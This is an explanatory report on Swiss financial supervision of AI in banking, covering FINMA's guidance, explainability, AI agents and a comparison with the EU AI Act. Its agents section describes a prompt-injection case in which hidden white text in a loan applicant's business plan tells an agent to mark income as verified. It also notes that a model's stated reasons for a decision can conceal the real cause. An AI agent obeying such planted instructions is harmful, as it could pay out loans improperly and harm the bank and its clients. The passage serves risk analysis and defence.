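### Explaining a decision

FINMA reports that AI results "often" cannot be understood, explained or reproduced, and so cannot be critically assessed, a stronger word than the "some" it uses for most other weaknesses. It examined applications more closely when institutions had to justify decisions to investors, clients, employees, the supervisory authority or the audit firm. Data protection law has separate rules on automated decisions.

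With a scorecard, the explanation is the calculation itself. An applicant might start with 600 points, lose 40 for existing debts and 25 for a short time in the job, and gain 15 for savings. The total is 550, below the 560 the bank requires. A loan officer can tell the applicant that the debts lowered the score most and that paying off some of them would raise it.

In a model made of hundreds of decision trees, the effect of debt on an applicant's score may depend on income, age and many other facts. Analysts often use Shapley values, which add the applicant's facts to the calculation one at a time, in every possible order, and average how much each fact changes the score. These amounts add up exactly to the difference between the applicant's score and the average score. They help an auditor see how the model calculates, but they don't prove that a given fact causes people to default. When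 two facts usually occur together, such as age and years in the job, the amount assigned to each also depends on technical choices that the applicant would never hear about.

### Can a large language model meet this test?

Suppose the bank now wants a large language model to read the business plans of self-employed applicants and recommend approval or rejection. FINMA says explainability includes understanding what drives an AI application "or the behaviour under different conditions". The "or" matters because a language model's drivers are hard to identify, while anyone with access can test its behaviour.

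Asking the model for its reasons is the easiest method, but it is unreliable. The model generates the explanation in the same way as any other text, and may cite weak sales forecasts when the applicant's surname changed the result. The bank can catch some of these cases by changing the surname and running the file again. If the recommendation changes, the stated reason was at best incomplete. Researchers have also linked parts of models' internal calculations to recognisable concepts. This requires access to those calculations, which a bank that rents a commercial model normally doesn't have, and the findings are too incomplete to justify one applicant's rejection.

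Even to reproduce a result, the bank would have to store the exact documents and instructions, stay on one version of the model and turn off random variation where the supplier allows it. The same file may still occasionally produce a different answer.

There is a good case for relying on tests of outcomes instead. The bank can run thousands of old files through the model, compare the recommendations with what happened, and measure errors separately for different groups. This directly measures how well the model does its job. A loan officer's account of a decision can also leave out some of what influenced it, and banks have long judged loan officers partly by the losses on their loans. A fluent explanation can do harm if it persuades staff to accept a bad recommendation.

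But knowing that the model is right in 94% of cases doesn't tell a rejected applicant why they were turned down, or help an auditor who questions one large loan. Outcome tests also reveal little about unusual businesses, because the bank has few old files on them. The tests seem sufficient for the bank's meeting-summary tool, and probably for a model that only decides which applications staff should read first, but they are a weak basis for letting a language model decide on credit by itself.

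The bank could avoid much of the problem by using the language model only to extract the sales, debts and rent from the business plan. An employee could check these figures against the document, and the scorecard could produce the decision. Outcome testing would then cover the extraction, and the bank could still explain the rejection.

### AI agents

An AI agent carries out tasks and uses other software with little human involvement. At the bank, an agent might request missing documents, look up an applicant's credit history, enter the figures, send the offer and pay out the loan. The 2024 guidance covers agents only indirectly, by treating autonomy as one of the factors that make harm more likely.

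FINMA addressed AI agents in its *Risk Monitor 2026*, published on 2 December 2026. According to Moneycab's *Finma erwartet steigende Risiken aus Cyberangriffen und Sanktionen* (2026), FINMA finds that agents create new operational risks and expects institutions to assess and monitor these before use and throughout operation. Corriere del Ticino's *Finma lancia l'allarme, in aumento i rischi per finanza svizzera* (2026) lists the report's eight principal risks, which include cyberattacks, outsourcing and information technology, but not AI. FINMA treats AI as a factor that affects these other risks, in keeping with its technology-neutral approach. Marianne Bourgoz, a member of FINMA's executive board, warned that institutions' use of AI must not advance faster than their ability to manage the resulting risks.

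Much of the concern is about what agents can access. Bourgoz said they could reach sensitive data, applications and business processes and carry out tasks there, which gives attackers new openings, Inside IT's *Finma warnt den Finanzplatz vor KI-Risiken* (2026) reports. One method she described is hiding instructions in websites or emails, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Rregullatori financiar zviceran paralajmëron për kërcënimet kibernetike nga inteligjenca artificiale* (2026). A loan applicant could, for example, put a line of white text in a business plan that tells the agent to mark the income as verified. An agent with access to the payment system could then pay out the loan, whereas a model that only summarises the plan might produce a wrong summary.

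Little detail is available on human review. EconoTimes' *FINMA Urges Stronger Controls for Autonomous AI in Swiss Finance* (2026), a short article on a minor news site, reports that FINMA wants firms to control system access and is examining when a person should review an agent's actions. The article gives no rule for deciding this. A reasonable rule would require approval before steps that are hard to reverse, such as payments, but let the agent request documents by itself. If staff had to approve every step, they would probably soon approve them without checking.

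Agents can also increase the dependence on a few shared providers. Netzwoche reports that FINMA's director, Stefan Walter, called this dependence critical. If several banks' agents run on the same language model, a faulty update could make all of them act wrongly at the same time.

Many of the 2024 controls carry over to agents with little change. The bank still needs an inventory entry, a responsible person, a risk class, documentation, independent review and a fallback. Other controls assume a model that produces an output and then waits for somebody to use it:

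- **Accuracy tests** compare a result with a known answer, but an agent can reach the right result by an unacceptable route, such as opening files it had no reason to read.
- **Drift monitoring** assumes that the bank knows which inputs to watch, while an agent may choose what to look up.
- **Override analysis** assumes that an employee sees the output before it takes effect. With an agent, the payment may already have gone out.
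- **Explainability** has to cover a sequence of actions as well as the final result.

An agent's errors also accumulate across steps. If it performs each of ten steps correctly 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, it completes the task correctly only about 82% of the time. Testing each step separately would make the agent look much more reliable than it is. The bank would also have to limit the agent's access and spending, log its every action and be able to stop it immediately. The 2024 guidance mentions none of these measures specifically, although the general duty to control operational risks is broad enough to cover them.

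### Later guidance and AI as a defence

In 2024, FINMA said it would refine its expectations on AI and publish them where necessary. Guidance 08/2024 still appears to be its only guidance devoted to AI, and Goldblum described it as current in July 2026. International bodies have moved in a similar direction. In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board, which sets global standards, "strongly" encouraged institutions to consider safeguards against the risks of AI, including autonomous systems, according to GMT8 Press' *Global regulatory agencies are calling for stronger oversight of AI* (2026).

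FINMA's Guidance 02/2026 on digital fraud draws on a survey of 19 institutions that revealed gaps in governance, detection and money-laundering controls, according to Finance Magnates' *42% of Swiss Financial Firms Have No Digital Fraud Policy, FINMA Finds* (2026). *Vom Risikofaktor zum Rettungsanker*, a commentary by the Swiss law firm Kellerhals Carrard, argues that institutions can hardly reach the level of fraud detection FINMA describes without more intelligent systems, and infers that AI is becoming part of the expected defence. It concedes that little has changed formally. *When machines attack* (Yong, 2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, likewise finds that the AI capabilities that help attackers can also speed up threat detection and incident response. A bank that buys an AI fraud detector to improve its defences will have another important model to test, monitor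 and document.

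## Switzerland's sector-by-sector approach compared with the EU AI Act

FINMA's reliance on general financial law is part of a wider Swiss policy. The federal government leaves most questions about AI to each sector's authorities, so a bank, a hospital and a railway can face different rules and supervisors. The EU AI Act, a 2024 regulation, applies across sectors and sets duties by risk category.

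### The decision of February 2025

In November 2023 the Federal Council commissioned an overview of the ways in which Switzerland could regulate AI. OFCOM's *Overview of artificial intelligence regulation* (2025), from the Federal Office of Communications, describes three approaches, each going further than the one before:

- continue to amend laws sector by sector, without new overarching rules;
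- also ratify the Council of Europe AI Convention, a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and implement it either minimally or more extensively;
- ratify the Convention and also regulate AI systems as products, on the model of the EU AI Act.

The Federal Council chose the second approach on 12 February 2025. It decided to ratify the Convention, amend laws by sector where possible and keep general rules for key areas of fundamental rights, such as data protection. Its press release, *AI regulation* (2025), gave healthcare and transport as examples of sectors where work would continue. Federal Councillor Albert Rösti signed the Convention on 27 March 2025, according to the Bern University of Applied Sciences' *Rechtliche Aspekte von KI* (2026). The signature does not yet bind Switzerland, because Parliament still has to approve ratification and voters can then call a referendum.

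States that ratify the Convention must uphold principles such as transparency, accountability and non-discrimination, provide legal remedies, and have a system for assessing the risks and impacts of AI. These obligations apply directly to public authorities, but states have much more freedom in how they treat private firms. OFCOM reads the Convention as applying to a private firm only where fundamental rights have some effect between private parties. The Convention clearly covers a tax office that uses AI to choose whom to audit, but it is less clear whether it covers a bank that uses AI to refuse a loan.

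The legal analysis that OFCOM published with the overview found that Swiss law already applies fully to AI, but that ratifying the Convention would require amendments. Swiss law had no general counterpart to the Convention's requirements for risk assessment and oversight, and its rules on transparency and remedies were insufficient. Voluntary industry commitments alone would not fill these gaps.

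OFCOM's *Überblick zu aktuellen sektoriellen Regulierungsaktivitäten im Zusammenhang mit Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2024) draws on a survey of 66 federal agencies, 41 of which replied. Four in five of those 41 considered a purely sectoral approach insufficient. They feared that some sectors would get rules late, that the rules would diverge, and that each agency would have to build up the same expertise.

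### The interim report of October 2026

On 28 October 2026 the Federal Council took note of the progress. The Federal Office of Justice is leading work on a draft act with rules on transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment, according to OFCOM's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The public consultation is due in spring 2027. The Federal Chancellery had given the end of 2026 as the date for the draft. Parliament will probably need at least another year after the consultation, so new duties seem unlikely before 2029.

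OFCOM also released a guide for associations and companies that want to write a voluntary AI code. The guide, which Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung* (2026) describes as a toolkit, offers blocks of text at three levels of detail and suggests a process for agreeing on them. A banking association could use it to draft a common promise to tell customers about AI, which would partly fill a gap in FINMA's 2024 guidance. However, a customer would struggle to enforce that promise unless the bank also put it in the contract.

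The other document released in October is a report on sector measures, based on a survey of all federal agencies. OFCOM's announcement lists transport, energy, health and media, but not finance, as examples of the sectors covered, and contains no new duty for banks or insurers.

The 2024 sector analysis covers finance in more detail. The Federal Council had asked the finance ministry's State Secretariat for International Finance (SIF) to review the legal framework for AI in finance by 2025. SIF provisionally agreed with FINMA that existing financial market laws already applied to AI. It did not want to regulate the technology itself and was looking only for specific amendments. OFCOM compares this with Switzerland's 2021 blockchain reform, in which most new provisions were technology-neutral and only a few were specific to blockchain. SIF's review was to determine whether FINMA needed further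 changes to its laws. SIF's own list of measures includes Guidance 08/2024 and an AI desk at FINMA that monitors AI systems and reviews cross-sector AI rules.

### How the EU AI Act applies to finance

The EU AI Act prohibits a few practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and imposes strict duties on high-risk systems. It imposes transparency duties on some other systems, such as chatbots, and almost no duties on the rest. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, two of which directly concern finance: assessing the creditworthiness of individuals, and assessing risks and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance.

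The list leaves out car insurance pricing, investment advice and loans to companies, and its entry on creditworthiness excludes fraud detection. The money-laundering monitor, which ranked highest of the three applications in the earlier example, isn't on the list either, because EU legislators were concerned mainly with health, safety and fundamental rights. FINMA also considers how a faulty model could affect the bank and its legal compliance.

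Most duties for high-risk systems fall on the provider, which develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The provider must manage risks, control data quality, write technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. Before release, it must also carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the requirements, and register the system in an EU database. For credit scoring, the provider does the conformity assessment itself.

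The deployer, which uses the system, must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. A deployer that uses AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance pricing must also assess the impact on fundamental rights before first use. A bank that builds its own credit model is both provider and deployer.

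Breaches of these duties can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For prohibited practices, the limits are €35 million or 7%.

The Act gives financial institutions some relief because EU financial law already regulates their internal governance. Complying with that law also meets most of the Act's duty to run a quality management system, as well as the deployer's duty to monitor. Institutions can keep the technical documentation and logs with their existing records. They still have to run the Act's risk management system, monitor their AI systems after release and report serious incidents.

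The duties for listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments to make the Act easier to implement while keeping its risk-based structure (Tistounet, 2026, *Digital Omnibus II*). EU legislators then moved the start to 2 December 2027. A system already in service by that date comes under these duties only if its design later changes significantly. This gives banks a reason to launch models early and leave them unchanged, which is a problem for models that need regular correction.

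### A financial supervisor with a cross-sector law

The EU AI Act applies across sectors, but the existing national financial supervisor normally enforces its duties when a regulated financial institution uses a high-risk system in direct connection with its financial services. A member state can choose another authority if it ensures coordination.

Germany's bill to implement the EU AI Act would make the Federal Network Agency the main authority for AI and BaFin, the federal financial supervisor, responsible for finance. The government sent the bill to the Bundesrat, the chamber of the German states, on 13 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Government submitted Act for the Implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. BaFin believes many firms already have a good basis for compliance in their existing governance and in the EU's rules on digital resilience.

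BaFin would therefore examine credit models with much the same expertise as FINMA, but with different powers. It could demand a provider's technical documentation and, under stricter conditions, its source code. If a system did not comply, BaFin could order corrections or stop its use. FINMA has to link a weak model to a breach of general financial law, whereas BaFin could act on a missing conformity assessment alone. Switzerland could give FINMA a similar role while keeping its specialised supervisors. OFCOM's overview suggests FINMA as the body to oversee the Convention's rules in finance.

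### A loan applicant in Zurich

Suppose the mid-sized bank uses its own credit-scoring model to assess a client who lives in Zurich, and rejects her. The EU AI Act doesn't apply, even if she is a German citizen. FINMA can ask for the tests, documentation and independent review described earlier, but the client cannot demand to see them.

Her own rights come mainly from the Swiss Data Protection Act. Article 21 requires the bank to tell her if software alone made a decision that has legal consequences for her or affects her significantly. She can then give her view and ask for a person to review it. The bank does not have to do this if it grants the loan she asked for, or if she expressly agreed to an automated decision. Article 25 also lets her ask for the logic behind an automated decision.

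Article 21 covers only decisions made by automated processing alone, so it doesn't apply if a loan officer looks at the score and makes the final decision. A bank can't avoid it by having someone click "confirm" without considering the case, but a client can't easily find out how carefully the officer looked. OFCOM suggested extending the duty to partly automated decisions even if Switzerland implements the Convention minimally. For bank clients, this could be one of the most useful changes in the coming draft.

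Anyone who deliberately fails to give the required information can be fined up to CHF 250,000. The fine is a criminal penalty for the responsible individual rather than the bank, and the authorities prosecute only if someone files a complaint. The Federal Data Protection and Information Commissioner can also investigate and order the bank to change its processing, but none of these measures entitles the client to a loan.

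### A loan applicant in Germany

Now suppose the bank opens a branch in Frankfurt in 2028, puts a new version of the model into service there, and rejects a client who lives in the city. The EU AI Act applies because the bank puts the system into service in the EU and the branch uses it there. The bank has to complete the conformity assessment, register the system and assess its impact on fundamental rights. As a provider from outside the EU, it may also need an authorised representative there. FINMA's expectations still apply because the branch belongs to a Swiss bank.

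The bank must tell the client that it uses a high-risk AI system to make or help make decisions about him, even if a loan officer makes the final decision. If the rejection significantly affects him and he believes it harms his fundamental rights, Article 86 gives him a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. He can also complain to the supervisory authority.

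EU data protection law gives the loan applicant further rights. In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A bank therefore can't always avoid the rules on automated decisions by having a loan officer make the final decision. In February 2025 the court added that people can ask for an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data.

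| | Client in Zurich | Client of the Frankfurt branch |
|---|---|---|
| Who supervises the model | FINMA | BaFin, alongside FINMA's supervision of the bank |
| Before the model goes live | Controls in proportion to the risk | Also conformity assessment, registration and impact assessment |
| When the client learns of the AI | If software alone rejects the application | Also if it only assists a loan officer |
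| What the client can demand | Human review and the logic of a fully automated decision | The same for automated decisions, and an explanation of the AI's role |
| Highest fine for breaches of these duties | CHF 250,000, for an individual | €15 million or 3% of turnover under the EU AI Act |

The EU AI Act's reach is less clear when the bank has no branch and lends from Zurich to someone who lives in Germany. The Act also covers a provider or deployer outside the EU if the system's output "is used in the Union". On a narrow reading, the output is the score, which the loan officer uses in Zurich, so the Act doesn't apply. On a broad reading, it applies because the decision is about a person in Germany. The rule is meant to stop companies from avoiding the Act by running their systems elsewhere, but that purpose doesn't settle whether it covers a bank that has always been in Zurich.

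A cautious bank would follow EU rules for all loans it markets in Germany. It should also check whether it can use the relief for financial institutions, which is meant for those subject to EU financial law. A bank regulated only in Switzerland may not qualify, so it could face more separate AI duties than a German competitor even though FINMA supervises its governance closely.

### Arguments about the sector approach

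The business federation economiesuisse supports the Swiss decision, arguing in *Gute Nachricht aus dem Bundesrat* that existing laws can already deal with many of the questions AI raises. Finance fits this argument well, since banks had to control their models and operational risks long before generative AI. FINMA can also focus on a new danger, such as agents with access to payments, without waiting for anyone to amend a list. The European Commission can amend Annex III to cover a new use only if that use meets conditions in the Act.

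This flexibility is more useful to FINMA and the bank than to the client. Mondaq counts the guidance as one of three layers of Swiss regulation for AI in finance, together with the financial market acts and, in future, the Convention. Only the acts currently bind a bank, and they don't mention AI. Firms have no clear answer on whether their bias tests are sufficient. EU law has not yet given firms much certainty either. Legislators changed the starting date only days before the duties were due to apply, and it remains unclear how far the AI Act applies to lenders outside the EU.

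The sector approach also avoids some duplication. OFCOM cites the EU's 2021 impact assessment, which estimated compliance costs of up to 4–5% of the investment in a high-risk system, plus a further 2–5% for checking compliance. For a CHF 1 million credit model, the total could reach CHF 100,000. The extra cost for a well-run bank is probably lower, because it already has to test and document the model for FINMA.

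Supporters of EU-style rules reply that a common standard opens the EU market to Swiss companies. This is a serious argument for makers of machines and medical devices. Switzerland and the EU have an agreement to recognise each other's conformity assessments, which covers 20 product sectors, and the EU AI Act affects 12 of them. But the agreement is about industrial products, so it does not help a bank sell loans. Providers of credit-scoring systems also assess themselves, so a bank has no outside certificate for the EU to recognise.

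The Swiss approach is weakest at protecting individuals. The clients in Zurich and Frankfurt could have the same income, debts and score but get quite different information about their rejections. Within Switzerland, FINMA at least supervises a bank's use of a model, while an online shop that scores its customers has no comparable supervisor. Swiss law also has only fragmentary rules on discrimination by private parties, as OFCOM acknowledges. FINMA protects clients as a group and doesn't decide their individual disputes.

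An explanation can show a rejected loan applicant that the bank entered the wrong income, a mistake the applicant is well placed to notice, although the EU's right to an explanation is still untested. Switzerland could provide most of this protection by extending Article 21 to partly automated decisions and adding a right to reasons, without copying the rest of the EU AI Act. The draft act's planned rules on transparency and non-discrimination leave room for this, but it is not yet settled how far they will bind private firms.

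### AI developers outside FINMA's supervision

All of this concerns firms that use AI, but in 2026 FINMA also warned about uncontrolled access to Mythos, a model from the American developer Anthropic that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Criminals could use such a model to break into a Swiss bank that had never used it or had a contract with Anthropic. The bank's AI inventory would not include Mythos, and testing its own models would not reduce the danger.

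FINMA can require the bank to repair software faster, test its defences and prepare to operate during an attack, but it cannot decide who gets access to Anthropic's model or require the company to test it before release. FINMA's inspections of service providers don't solve this problem, because even if a bank rented a model from Anthropic, FINMA would be concerned with the service to that bank, and the attacker might be another customer or a thief.

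The EU AI Act requires developers whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks to evaluate the models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break these rules. Swiss banks also benefit if a developer makes its model safer worldwide, but Swiss authorities have no part in enforcing the rules and no right under the Act to receive the incident reports. The rules apply only to models that a developer places on the EU market, and they do little against criminals who already have a copy.

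EU supervisors therefore work through banks as well. In July 2026 the European Central Bank asked the significant banks it supervises to present measures against AI-enabled cyberattacks by the end of October, according to Fiedler's *EZB fordert von Banken Aktionspläne gegen KI-Cyberangriffe* (2026). In August the Financial Stability Board published a letter on the risks of frontier models that emphasized cyber risk, according to the International Capital Market Association's *Artificial intelligence regulatory developments tracker*.

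Switzerland is too small a market to control access to such models alone, so it relies heavily on international agreements. It will host an AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* (Schurter, 2026) reports that members from all parliamentary groups in the National Council, the larger chamber of Parliament, want the summit to focus on global AI risks. In November 2026 the Federal Council nevertheless opposed a motion calling for international rules on severe AI risks, although it partly shared the motion's aim (Inside IT, *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab*, 2026).
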